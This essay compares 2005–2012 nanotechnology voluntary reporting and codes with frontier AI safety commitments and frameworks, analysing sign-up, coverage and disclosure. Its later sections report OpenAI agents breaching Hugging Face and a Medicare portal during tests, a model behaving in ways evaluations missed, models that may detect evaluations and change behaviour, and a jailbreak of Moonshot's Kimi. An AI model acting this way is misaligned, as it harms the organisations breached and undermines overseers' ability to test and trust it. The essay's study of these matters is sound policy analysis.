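# What the nanotechnology voluntary codes teach about frontier AI safety commitments

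## What is being compared, and why?

Nanotechnology is the design and manufacture of materials and devices at the scale of nanometres, or billionths of a metre. Between about 2005 and 2012, governments and companies in the United States and Europe tried to manage its risks mostly through voluntary reporting programmes, codes of conduct and risk assessment methods that anyone could download. Since 2023, the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have also made voluntary safety promises, first to the US government and then at an international summit. Several of the nanotechnology programmes had ended or stalled by 2012, so their record is long enough to suggest what may happen to the AI promises.

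### Soft law and binding rules

Lawyers call such voluntary measures soft law. Marchant (2019), in *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, defines soft law as instruments that set substantive expectations government cannot directly enforce, such as private standards, professional guidelines, codes of conduct and certification programmes. Hard law consists of binding statutes and regulations, which an authority can enforce with penalties.

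Both technologies have been subject to soft law and to binding rules. In nanotechnology, the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program (NMSP) was soft law. From 2008, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies to submit what they knew about their nanomaterials, and a company that ignored the invitation broke no law. EPA's 2011 rule on carbon nanotubes (tiny cylinders of carbon) was binding and required manufacturers to notify the agency before they marketed a new use. In AI, the promises that seven companies made to the US government in July 2023 are soft law. California's Senate Bill 53 is binding and requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a document setting out how they handle catastrophic risk (quoted in METR, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025).

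The border between hard and soft law is blurred, and soft law varies in strength. Abbott, Marchant and Corley (2012), in *Soft Law Oversight Mechanisms for Nanotechnology*, describe a continuum. They place schemes like EPA's former Performance Track near the hard end. It gave fewer inspections and faster permits to firms that adopted an approved environmental management system. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme has external monitoring, and a firm that refuses to take part cannot belong to the American Chemistry Council. A free-standing code with vague principles is much softer than either. Calling an arrangement "voluntary" means only that companies choose whether to join, and there may still be consequences for a company that joins and then does nothing.

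### Why nanomaterials began with voluntary measures

An engineered nanomaterial is a material deliberately made with structures of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. At that size, a substance can behave differently from the same substance in bulk. EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) said that the special properties that make these materials useful may also make some of them hazardous under specific conditions, and that nobody had enough information to assess the risk fully. Assessing risk requires knowing how toxic a substance is and how much people or wildlife are exposed to it. For nanomaterials, EPA still needed to understand both, along with how to characterise the materials, how to detect them in the environment and where they go once released. Experts at a consultation EPA held in September 2007 disagreed about what to measure. Several thought virtually every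 physical property mattered to some degree, while others wanted to concentrate on the properties most likely to cause harm because testing costs money.

An agency in that position has trouble writing a regulation. Abbott and his colleagues add that the technology took many forms and had no universally agreed definition, that products changed quickly, and that the expected benefits discouraged zealous rule-making. A voluntary programme seemed likely to produce information sooner, and EPA said it started one because it wanted "to quickly learn" about the materials already on sale. Some commenters on the plan wanted EPA to issue regulations instead, and others wanted both. In its launch notice, *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* (2008), EPA kept its statutory powers in reserve and said the data it received in the first six months would be a factor in deciding whether to compel companies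 to report. Scholars use the term "shadow of the state" for a credible threat that binding rules will follow if voluntary measures fail.

### Four kinds of nanotechnology measure

Abbott and colleagues counted eleven soft law mechanisms for nanotechnology in the United States, in the European Union and across borders. They also cite a simpler classification by Christoph Meili and Markus Widmer, who divide such mechanisms into four types: reporting schemes, risk management systems, codes of conduct, and guidelines and other aids.

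A voluntary reporting scheme asks companies to give a government data on what they make and its hazards. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched its Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program (NMSP) in January 2008 with two tracks. In the basic programme, a company submitted information it already held, such as a material's physical properties, its uses, and the precautions workers took. In the in-depth programme, a company agreed to sponsor new tests under a plan it drew up with EPA. The United Kingdom and Australia ran similar national schemes.

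A risk management system gives a company a set method for judging its own product. The chemical manufacturer DuPont and the campaign group Environmental Defense published the best-known one, the Nano Risk Framework, in 2007. It has six steps: describe the material and its application, profile its life cycle, evaluate the risks, assess how to manage them, decide and document the decision, then review it as new information arrives. A company using the framework has to acknowledge gaps in the data and explain how it dealt with them. CENARIOS, a European system developed in 2006, also required firms that wanted to use its label to be audited by an outside testing company, TÜV SÜD.

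Codes of conduct set out general principles. In February 2008 the European Commission adopted a code for nanotechnology research based on seven principles, including precaution, sustainability and accountability. The Commission addressed it first to member states, which were to encourage researchers to follow it. In the same year, British sponsors launched a code for businesses, the Responsible NanoCode, on a "comply or explain" basis, under which a firm either follows a principle or explains why it hasn't. They described the code as transitional guidance while governments worked out what regulation they needed.

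Guidelines offer practical advice. For example, the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a research body without regulatory powers, issued *Approaches to Safe Nanotechnology* in 2005 to help employers protect workers who handle nanomaterials.

These codes can't all be judged by the same measure. Participation is a sensible measure of a reporting scheme but close to meaningless for a guide that anyone may read. Abbott and colleagues report that people had downloaded the Nano Risk Framework about 10,000 times by March 2011, but they found little public information on whether companies applied it or what changed when they did.

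### What the AI companies promised

The case for starting with soft law in AI is much like the case for nanomaterials. Marchant points to applications that cut across industries and agencies, development too fast for rule-makers to match, uncertain risks, and governments that fear losing ground to foreign competitors. He adds that some of AI's possible harms fall within no existing agency's remit. He calls soft law a second-best solution that is often "the only game in town", at least initially. *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Historical Uses of Soft Law Governance* (Gutierrez, Marchant and Tournas, 2020) treats AI as the latest in a line of technologies to test the limits of regulation. The same three scholars introduced a special journal issue on that history, which includes an article on nanotechnology. According to ASU News, in *ASU experts produce special Jurimetrics issue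 on soft law* (2021), the Charles Koch Foundation funded the project, which examined soft law as an alternative to regulation, which can hinder innovation and go out of date. That starting point leans towards voluntary measures, although Marchant's own 2012 survey of the nanotechnology programmes did little to recommend them.

The first large set of AI promises came on 21 July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments. The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), covers the following:

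- internal and external red-teaming, in which testers try to draw dangerous or harmful behaviour out of a model;
- work towards sharing information on risks among companies and with governments;
- protection of unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy;
- rewards for outsiders who find and report flaws;
- ways for users to recognise AI-generated sound and images;
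- public reports on what each significant new model can do, where it falls short and how the company tested it for safety;
- research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
- development of AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The commitments' scope and duration both matter for the comparison. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to generative models more powerful overall than the best then available, so it did not cover OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The White House described them as "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

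In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Ee and O'Brien noted that companies had committed to testing their models without saying how a bad result would affect the decision to release one.

Ten months later, a second set of promises took up that question. On 21 May 2024, in connection with a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included China's Zhipu.ai and most of the large American developers, and METR counts four more that joined later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) committed each company to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. Each company would set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, explain how it would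 stay below them, and assign people and resources to doing so. "In the extreme", a company would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not bring the risk under the threshold.

That is a much stronger promise than anything in the 2023 text, but the document also gives companies considerable discretion. Their approaches "may evolve", provided they publish the changes and the reasons for them. They may withhold information from the public if disclosing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They must explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess their risks and their adherence to the framework, so a company could apparently meet this commitment by explaining that no outsiders do.

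### How a safety framework should work

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company published one that September. By December 2025, METR could compare twelve. The core of the design has four parts:

- a capability threshold, which names a level of dangerous ability;
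- an evaluation, which tests whether a model has reached it;
- safeguards, which the company must have in place once a model does;
- a decision to halt deployment or further development if the safeguards fall short.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version that METR reviewed, shows the sequence. One of its "High" thresholds is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. If evaluations find that a new model can do this, OpenAI needs suitable security controls while development continues, and may not release the model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. The higher "Critical" threshold covers a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. At that level, safeguards must be in place even during development, and OpenAI's guidelines call for a halt to development until it has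 specified what safeguards would be adequate. An internal safety group makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains.

Actual frameworks depart from this pattern. Of the twelve, METR found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. They also differ in how much they leave to judgement. Elon Musk's company xAI required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark before release. An outsider with access to the results could check that figure in a way that nobody can check "sufficiently minimise", though a precise number may still measure the wrong thing.

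The Nano Risk Framework is the nanotechnology measure closest to this design, since both give a company a procedure for judging its own product. The AI version also names in advance a result that should stop the work. The White House and Seoul texts are more like codes of conduct. Neither sets up a programme like the NMSP, in which a government agency invites companies to send it data on their products, then reports on what it receives.

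### Four claims to test

The nanotechnology record can be used as evidence for four claims about voluntary measures. Some of these claims come from critics of particular programmes, and others come from scholars who study soft law in general. It is an open question whether any of them holds for AI.

One criticism of voluntary codes is that few companies join them. Marchant expects the "good guys" to comply with soft law and the "bad guys" to stay away. The Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009) made this criticism of the NMSP, whose submissions covered less than a tenth of the nanomaterials that EPA thought were probably in commercial production. The Fund had written the Nano Risk Framework with DuPont, so it did not object to voluntary measures as such. A count of members means little without the number of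 companies that could have joined, and a single company that stays out may matter more than a dozen members if its products are the dangerous ones.

Abbott and colleagues concluded that none of the eleven nanotechnology mechanisms engaged in significant monitoring. To apply this claim to AI, one has to distinguish between testing what a model can do and verifying that its developer did what it had promised, which are easy to confuse. An outside laboratory may test a model thoroughly and never try to verify that the developer kept its promises.

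The complaint that little is disclosed is about companies that do take part. Many firms in the NMSP marked some of their data as confidential business information, which a regulator may see but the public may not. The Seoul text also has an exception for commercial secrets. Even a long report can leave out the one result a reader needs to judge the risk.

The last claim has two opposite versions, that voluntary measures prepare the way for law and that they postpone it. Ee and O’Brien asked whether the 2023 commitments would be "a building block for or a blocker to" regulation. The order of events cannot settle the question, because a voluntary programme followed some years later by a statute is consistent with both versions. Better evidence would be a rule that relies on the programme's data or methods, or an official who cites the programme as a reason to wait.

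## Why did so few nanotechnology companies take part, and is AI different?

EPA tried to make its voluntary reporting programme, the NMSP, easy to join. It invited anyone who made, imported, processed or used engineered nanomaterials for commercial purposes, and researchers could also take part. The basic track asked only for existing data. EPA supplied a form for this, modelled on the one that companies must file before they start making a new chemical, but companies could leave parts of it blank or send the data in any other format.

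The in-depth track, in which companies sponsored new tests, demanded much more. A company's plan, drawn up with EPA, could include toxicity tests, studies of where the material goes once it escapes, measurements of exposure, and checks on whether protective equipment worked. A sponsor could take on all or part of the plan, alone or with others. EPA expected to run both tracks for two years but accepted that some testing would take longer.

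Commenters on the draft plan had warned EPA that participants in voluntary schemes often submit nothing until the late stages, so EPA set a target of six months for the basic track. By its own account, EPA also approached over 150 companies and 11 trade associations through letters, phone calls and meetings, and its managers and staff presented the programme at more than 30 conferences and other gatherings. An advisory committee that had worked on the idea in 2005 listed several tests of such a programme's success and put the rate of participation first.

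### Who joined

By the target date in late July 2008, 16 companies and trade associations had submitted data on 91 materials. By 8 December there were 29 participants and 123 materials. The programme ended in December 2009, and Abbott and colleagues put the final count at 31 companies and 132 materials.

The 29 participants were equal to about 18% of the 161 companies and associations that EPA had approached, although some may have come forward without an invitation. A head count is also a crude measure, because a trade association counts as one participant however many producers it represents. The list that EPA published in October 2008 includes an association of carbon black makers and another of synthetic silica producers, as well as some of the largest chemical companies in the world, among them BASF, Dow, DuPont and Bayer. Two participants had claimed their own names as confidential.

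Seven more companies had promised in December 2008 to submit data. Over the following year, the number of participants rose by two. If EPA counted participants the same way throughout, at least five of the seven never submitted any.

Four companies joined the in-depth track: SouthWest NanoTechnologies, Swan Chemicals, Unidym and Selah Technologies. All four offered carbon nanotubes or another carbon nanoparticle, so no company volunteered to test a metal or metal oxide. None of the large chemical companies on the October list volunteered to test anything. EPA concluded that most companies were not inclined to test their nanomaterials voluntarily.

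### What share of the market did they cover?

To work out a coverage rate, EPA needed to know how many nanomaterials were on sale, but nobody had a complete list. It built a rough one from two databases. A company called Nanowerk kept a catalogue of materials for sale. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, compiled an inventory of consumer products whose makers claimed, or seemed to claim, that they contained nanomaterials.

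Nanowerk's catalogue listed 2,084 potential nanomaterials. EPA removed those outside the programme's interests and those that the law would treat as new chemicals, then grouped entries with the same molecular identity, which left 199 chemicals. Many of these seemed to be available only for research or to order, so EPA counted a chemical as commercially relevant only if the catalogue listed at least five commercial forms. About 55 met this test. EPA found 48 in the consumer inventory, where it required only one product. After removing the overlap and adding what companies had reported to the programme, EPA arrived at 91 commercially relevant chemicals.

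Companies had submitted data on 28 of those 91 (31%). For 13 of the 28, the submissions covered only research and development. Companies reported commercial production of the other 15, or 16% of the 91.

EPA also estimated that participants had left out about 90% of the individual nanomaterials likely to be on sale. This figure is much worse because EPA counted different forms of the same chemical as separate nanomaterials. Rutile, a crystal form of titanium dioxide, is one chemical, but 10-nanometre and 20-nanometre rutile particles are two nanomaterials. A company that reported only the smaller particles would put rutile on EPA's list of reported substances but leave the larger particles unreported.

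| What EPA counted | Covered by submissions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Commercially relevant chemicals, any submission | 28 of 91 | 31% |
| Commercially relevant chemicals, reported as in commercial production | 15 of 91 | 16% |
| Individual nanomaterials likely to be on sale | EPA's estimate | about 10% |
| Types chosen for international safety testing | 12 of 14 | 86% |

The last row comes from a list of 14 representative nanomaterials that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, had picked for safety testing. Only iron and dendrimers, which are branching polymer molecules, were missing from the submissions. The programme's coverage can therefore be 10% or 86%, depending on the measure. The higher figure means that EPA received some information about nearly every important type of material. The lower figure is more useful for judging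 hazards, because size and shape can change how a substance behaves.

These rates are imprecise. The databases included foreign suppliers and products, such as cosmetics, outside the chemicals law EPA was working under, which makes coverage look worse than it was. Other flaws make it look better. Neither database listed every supplier, and participants reported four commercial chemicals that appeared in neither. The 91 chemicals also exclude carbon nanotubes, which EPA classed as new chemicals, although Nanowerk listed more than 400 of them. EPA counted only submissions received by 1 September 2008, so the final coverage was probably a little higher.

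EPA nevertheless wrote in January 2009 that the programme "can be considered successful", because companies had supplied data it could not otherwise have obtained within a year, and because it now understood better which materials were on the market and which were still in laboratories. Both may well be true, but EPA was judging the programme against what it had known in 2007, so almost any submission counted as progress. The programme had still missed most of what it was looking for in the market, and the same report lists "a higher rate of participation" among the things still needed.

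### Britain and Australia

Turnout was also low in the UK. The environment department opened a similar scheme there in September 2006 and had received 11 submissions by December 2008, nine from industry and two from academia, according to EPA, which cited the department's seventh quarterly update. EPA heard from more organisations in the first six months of its programme than the UK department did in over two years, though this comparison does not account for the size of the two industries.

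Australia asked companies and researchers to report voluntarily what types of nanomaterials they were using there as industrial chemicals during 2008, in what volumes, and what data they held. Canada, meanwhile, was preparing a compulsory survey.

EPA said it had learned from other countries' schemes that a voluntary programme needs confidentiality, outreach and deadlines. It had provided all three, so careless design probably wasn't what kept American companies away.

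### Why companies stayed away

Abbott and colleagues give several reasons for the low participation, many of which they heard from people in industry and government at a conference at Arizona State University in March 2011. These people were informed, but they were recalling a programme that had closed a year or more earlier. Nobody seems to have surveyed the companies that stayed out, though EPA documents support much of what was said at the conference.

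According to Abbott and colleagues, the most important reason was that companies saw little to gain from joining and something to lose. Joining might attract the attention of regulators, campaigners and journalists. This fear had some basis. EPA listed among the programme's successes that it had helped the agency identify, and follow up with, several companies that needed to file legal notices for their carbon nanotubes and fullerenes (hollow molecules of carbon). A cautious company lawyer would have seen this as a reason not to join, particularly as EPA had made clear that joining did not relieve companies of any legal duty.

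Companies were also unsure what EPA would do with their data, especially in the in-depth track. EPA warned that it might make reporting compulsory, but this gave individual companies much less reason to respond well than it gave the industry as a whole. A single company could hardly change the overall turnout, and it would bear the full consequences if its own data looked bad.

Definitions were also a problem. EPA chose to give examples of the materials it wanted to hear about rather than define them strictly. Some companies couldn't tell whether they were covered, and others did not want their products described as nanotechnology. Manufacturers were confused even about the legal status of carbon nanotubes, and EPA did not publish a notice clarifying it until October 2008, three months after the target date for submissions.

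Nanomaterials were also used in many different kinds of business, and one or two trade associations could not speak for them all. EPA had little idea which companies handled nanomaterials, so it could not write to them, and the programme was meant to help it find out. Smaller businesses also faced more paperwork than they were used to. The optional form was 16 pages long, EPA wanted a separate submission for each material, and commenters had warned that filling in the whole form could burden companies unfamiliar with chemicals law.

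Only four companies agreed to sponsor tests in the in-depth track, while 31 submitted existing data in the basic track. Confusion over definitions and a scattered industry cannot explain this gap, because companies in the basic track had already heard of the programme, accepted that they worked with nanomaterials and given EPA their details. The more likely explanation is the cost of testing and the risk of handing a regulator an unwelcome result.

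### Counting the AI companies the same way

EPA had to estimate how much of the nanotechnology market it was missing. Missing companies are easier to count in AI, because few companies can train a leading model and they are well known. The Seoul commitments grew from sixteen signatories to twenty in February 2025, when Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined days before the follow-up summit in Paris (MLex, 2025).

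All of them had promised a safety framework by that summit, but METR had found only twelve by December 2025, or 60%. According to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. METR also did not count IBM, which had summarised its existing AI governance practices, or Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones.

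Missing the deadline seems to have made little difference to most of them. An early 2025 version of the METR list names the same six companies and Nvidia, so only Nvidia caught up over the rest of the year. If only frameworks with capability thresholds count, the rate falls to nine of the twenty signatories, or 45%.

Using only signatories as the denominator makes the rate look better, though, because it leaves out every company that never signed. A fairer denominator for late 2026 might be eight large American developers, France's Mistral, and nine leading Chinese developers. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed the Chinese developers' disclosures in a study reported in The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

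| Developer | Signed the Seoul commitments | Framework on METR's list, late 2025 | Revision on METR's list, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Yes, in 2025 | Yes | No |
| Mistral | Yes | No | – |
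| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | Yes | No | – |
| MiniMax | Yes, in 2025 | No | – |
| Alibaba | No | No | – |
| Baidu | No | No | – |
| ByteDance | No | No | – |
| DeepSeek | No | No | – |
| Moonshot | No | No | – |
| StepFun | No | No | – |
| Tencent | No | No | – |

Eleven of the eighteen developers (61%) signed, and eight (44%) had published a framework. All eight American developers had a framework and none of the nine Chinese developers did, so the averages describe neither group. As with nanomaterials, the rate depends on which companies are included. Adding IBM and Inflection, which also signed, would lower the American share with a framework to eight out of ten.

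Only four of the eight frameworks showed any revision by late 2025. Anthropic has since revised its own repeatedly. METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.0 in February 2026, two more versions in April, another in May, and then version 3.4. A new version number shows that the company is still working on the document, but not whether its promises became stricter or looser. A framework unchanged since early 2025 has not necessarily been neglected, but models have changed so quickly that it would describe tests for a much weaker generation of systems.

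A Chinese company could have published a framework during 2026, but SemiAnalysis's findings make a large change unlikely. It reviewed 857 models that the nine companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and found published safety results specific to the model for 31 of them (3.6%). For nine models, the results were available by launch. No major Chinese developer had released a leading text model together with public tests of its cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, the kind of tests that safety frameworks rely on.

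The 3.6% figure counts only what companies published, and they may have tested more in private. It also gives a minor release the same weight as a flagship and goes back to 2021, two years before any company had a safety framework. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, so this study doesn't show how large the gap is. Several leading American companies have, however, published safety reports for some major launches.

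### Are the companies outside the problem?

Most of the reasons that kept nanotechnology companies away hardly apply to the large American AI developers. Governments already know who these developers are. Regulators, campaigners and journalists already watch them, so signing a commitment brings little extra attention. Some manufacturers avoided the word "nanotechnology", but AI companies are generally keen to say that their models are at the frontier.

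Joining the AI commitments also required less of companies. EPA asked companies for facts about products they were already selling, while governments at Seoul asked them to write their own policies for what they would do in future. High sign-up is therefore weaker evidence of commitment than it looks. Participation fell at each step that required more work, from twenty signatures to twelve frameworks to nine with capability thresholds. Participation in the NMSP fell in a similar way between the track for existing data and the track for new tests.

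Three Chinese companies signed the Seoul commitments, so nationality did not rule them out. But a company that already answers to Beijing may see little use in a further promise made abroad. According to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*, a number of China's safeguards come from the government and do not depend on voluntary promises. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes a system of duties on developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. Suspicion of American motives may also discourage Chinese companies from signing. In September 2026, after Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development at the frontier, the state newspaper China Daily compared their proposal to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

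Some companies that did not sign the Seoul commitments still have safety policies. DeepSeek says that it assesses safety and uses red-teaming throughout development, and it advises people who run its AI agents to restrict what the agents may do and to require human approval for significant operations. Tencent has its own safety framework, which covers data, algorithms and operations. By SemiAnalysis's reading, however, China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users. They do not require developers to assess the dangers that come from a model's capabilities or to publish such an assessment. The Seoul frameworks are meant to deal with those dangers, so Chinese law does not make up for the missing signatures.

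The gap matters because the risk of catastrophe does not seem confined to the one or two most capable models in the world. If it were, and signatories had built both, it would make little difference that StepFun never signed. The Indian Express article notes that American and Chinese developers together make the vast majority of the models that could power an agent able to carry out a cyber breach by itself. Chinese developers have also increasingly favoured open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Someone turned away by one company's safeguards can look for a model with weaker ones, or try to strip the safeguards from an open-weight model.

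Non-participation therefore does more damage in AI than it did in nanotechnology. When a nanotube manufacturer ignored EPA, the agency lacked that company's data, but the data from BASF and DuPont were just as useful. An AI developer outside the commitments can make the signatories' safeguards less useful. Mint reports that Moonshot, which did not sign, began a review after researchers got its Kimi models to reveal how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons. Help with biological weapons is among the dangers that the American frameworks most commonly try to prevent.

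High sign-up has thus done what EPA could not do, which was to find companies and persuade them to come forward, but only for one part of the AI industry. Much of the remaining risk has moved to developers outside the commitments, though signatories still pose some of it. In September 2026 Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal, even though OpenAI had signed the commitments at Seoul, published a framework and revised it.

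## What did regulators and the public learn from voluntary disclosure?

A company that joins a voluntary scheme may still tell outsiders very little. Sometimes nobody has run the relevant test. Sometimes the company has the result but doesn't give it to the regulator. And sometimes the regulator has the result but can't publish it, usually because the company has claimed confidentiality. These gaps need different remedies. For example, requiring companies to report the results they have doesn't make them run new tests.

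### What companies sent to EPA

Most submissions to the NMSP described a material's physical and chemical properties, its actual or planned uses, the basics of how the company made it, and the precautions people took when handling it. EPA reported that very few contained a study of the material's toxicity or of what happens to it in the environment. The Environmental Defense Fund estimated that at most a few percent of the nanomaterials had such data.

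Since the basic track asked only for existing data, a submission without a toxicity study could mean that the company had never done one or had left it out. The Fund took the missing data as confirmation that only a small fraction of nanomaterials had been studied properly. In the same press release, it complained that EPA could not tell whether submissions were complete or selective. Both complaints are fair, but the second weakens the first, because if companies chose what to send, thin submissions are poor evidence of how little testing they had done.

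Still, most of the gap probably exists because companies didn't have the data. A company with a reassuring toxicity study had good reason to submit it, and only four companies agreed to sponsor new tests.

The law did little to help EPA get safety data. The Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank that favours stronger regulation, explained why in *Out of Hibernation*. EPA could require companies to report health and environmental data only if the data already existed, so a company that had never tested its product had nothing to report. To order new tests, EPA first had to find that a chemical "may present an unreasonable risk", which is hard to do without hazard data.

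There is better evidence that companies withheld other information from EPA. Some reported coated particles without identifying the coating, although several experts at EPA's 2007 consultation had singled out surface modification as potentially important. A manufacturer would normally know which coating it had used. EPA also found that some submissions lacked details of manufacturing, processing and use, and it was unsure whether each participant had reported all of its nanomaterials.

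Richard Denison, a scientist at the Fund, had helped design an earlier version of the programme. Before the launch, he warned in *Comments on EPA's "Concept Paper for the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program"* (2007) that if only the more visible or more responsible companies took part, their data "could mislead more than it could assist".

### What EPA could pass on

Many companies claimed some of their data as confidential business information, which limited what EPA could say about individual submissions. EPA posted the non-confidential submissions on its website. When a submission was confidential, EPA posted an edited copy if the company supplied one, so companies that didn't apparently kept their whole submissions out of public view. EPA's interim report consists largely of totals and charts, so readers can learn roughly how many metal oxides were reported, but seldom what a manufacturer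 knew about a particular product.

In 2007, Denison worried that governments would give up too much openness to attract companies. After a poor turnout in Britain and a Danish survey that drew too few responses to be worth publishing, officials at the OECD were discussing wider confidentiality and limits on how governments could use the data. He objected that public trust was one reason for having these programmes, and that it depended on making solid information available.

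In its defence, EPA said that it knew the market better and had learned what precautions companies took. Information on materials still in laboratories helped it plan its own research. EPA reviewed each submission much as it would review a new chemical, and by January 2009 it had found none that warranted action to prevent an unreasonable risk. That finding is weak evidence that the materials were safe, because EPA had so few toxicity studies to review.

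### What AI developers don't know about their own models

Leading AI developers do far more hazard testing than most of the nanomaterial companies did, but their models still surprise them. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's account of an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored use, the model behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations "had not captured".

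More testing may not fully close this gap. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) distinguishes ordinary commercial secrecy, which disclosure can cure, from the opacity of a model that detects an evaluation and changes its behaviour. Rost argues that even full access to the model's weights and training logs would not resolve the second problem. He compared six governance arrangements using only his own ratings, and he offers the wider pattern he found as a hypothesis. A nanotube behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, but a model might not, so an AI developer could report every result honestly and still mislead a regulator.

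### Scoring what companies publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose about their foundation models, which are general-purpose models used to build other products. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three editions since 2023.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) lists 100 items that a company could disclose. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build the model, such as training data, computing power and labour; 30 concern the model itself, including its evaluations and safeguards; and 36 concern its distribution, use and effects. A company's score is the number of items on which it has disclosed enough. The researchers ask each company to submit a report, and if a company declines, they search for the information themselves.

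| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Top score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers' own search |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies' reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from 7 companies, researchers' search for 6 |

The average therefore rose by 21 points and then fell by about 17. Neither change is a clean measure of how open companies had become. In 2024, companies could disclose new information in their reports, and they did so for an average of 16.6 items each. This was real disclosure, but the researchers had to ask for it. In 2025, the researchers replaced the original list of items and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Stanford University (2025) cautioned readers about the new criteria when it announced the fall.

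Comparing companies is safer than comparing years, since all the companies were scored on the same new list. Between 2024 and 2025, Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5 and Google 6, while OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Some companies also stopped publishing certain information. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

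Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle of the 2025 table. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to earn a high one.

The index gives a model's water use the same weight as an evaluation of its dangers, so a company can score high while the public learns little about severe risks. IBM came top with 95, although METR does not count IBM's published policy as a safety framework. xAI's framework sets a precise numerical condition for releasing a model, but the company tied for last with 14.

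The Future of Life Institute, a US think tank, also had trouble getting answers when it graded nine leading developers on safety in July 2026. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not respond to its survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

### What a system card contains

A system card is a safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. It typically describes the tests run for useful and dangerous abilities, their results, and the safeguards added. It is the AI disclosure most like an NMSP submission, but the contents are almost reversed. Nanomaterial companies described their products and how people used them, but said little about hazards. AI companies tend to publish hazard evaluations, but Wan and colleagues found them most secretive about training data, computing power, and how people use the finished model.

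The evaluations are hard to check because companies often said little about their methods and gave too little detail for anyone else to repeat a test. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that was trained on the questions may do well without having the ability, or the good behaviour, that the test is supposed to measure.

Timing is another weakness of system cards. Companies publish them when they launch a model, but may learn something important months before or after. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*, OpenAI acknowledged that its past disclosures were "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". It had often waited until it could collect several findings in one report, or had saved them for a new model's system card. A model used only internally may never get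 a card.

Many released models have no published safety results. SemiAnalysis found that such results were rare among Chinese developers and that most came out only after launch.

### When OpenAI knew, and when others did

In two incidents in 2026, OpenAI agents breached other organisations' systems during tests. One involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and the other involved a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The dates for Hugging Face come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Most of those for Medicare come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and texts released to the Australian parliament.

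| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gained access | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI knew | 20 July | By 12 August |
| The affected organisation knew | By 16 July | 11 September |
| The public knew of the breach | 16 July | By 24 September |
| The public knew of OpenAI's role | Later in July | By 24 September |

Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI can't be blamed for withholding what it did not yet know, and no reporting rule would have helped during those days. But a developer that learns what its agents did only after the victim has announced it is not monitoring them well enough.

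In the Medicare case, OpenAI was likewise unaware of the breach at first. It found the breach only because it reviewed earlier training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack. There were billions of runs, and almost eight weeks had passed by the time its security team documented the breach.

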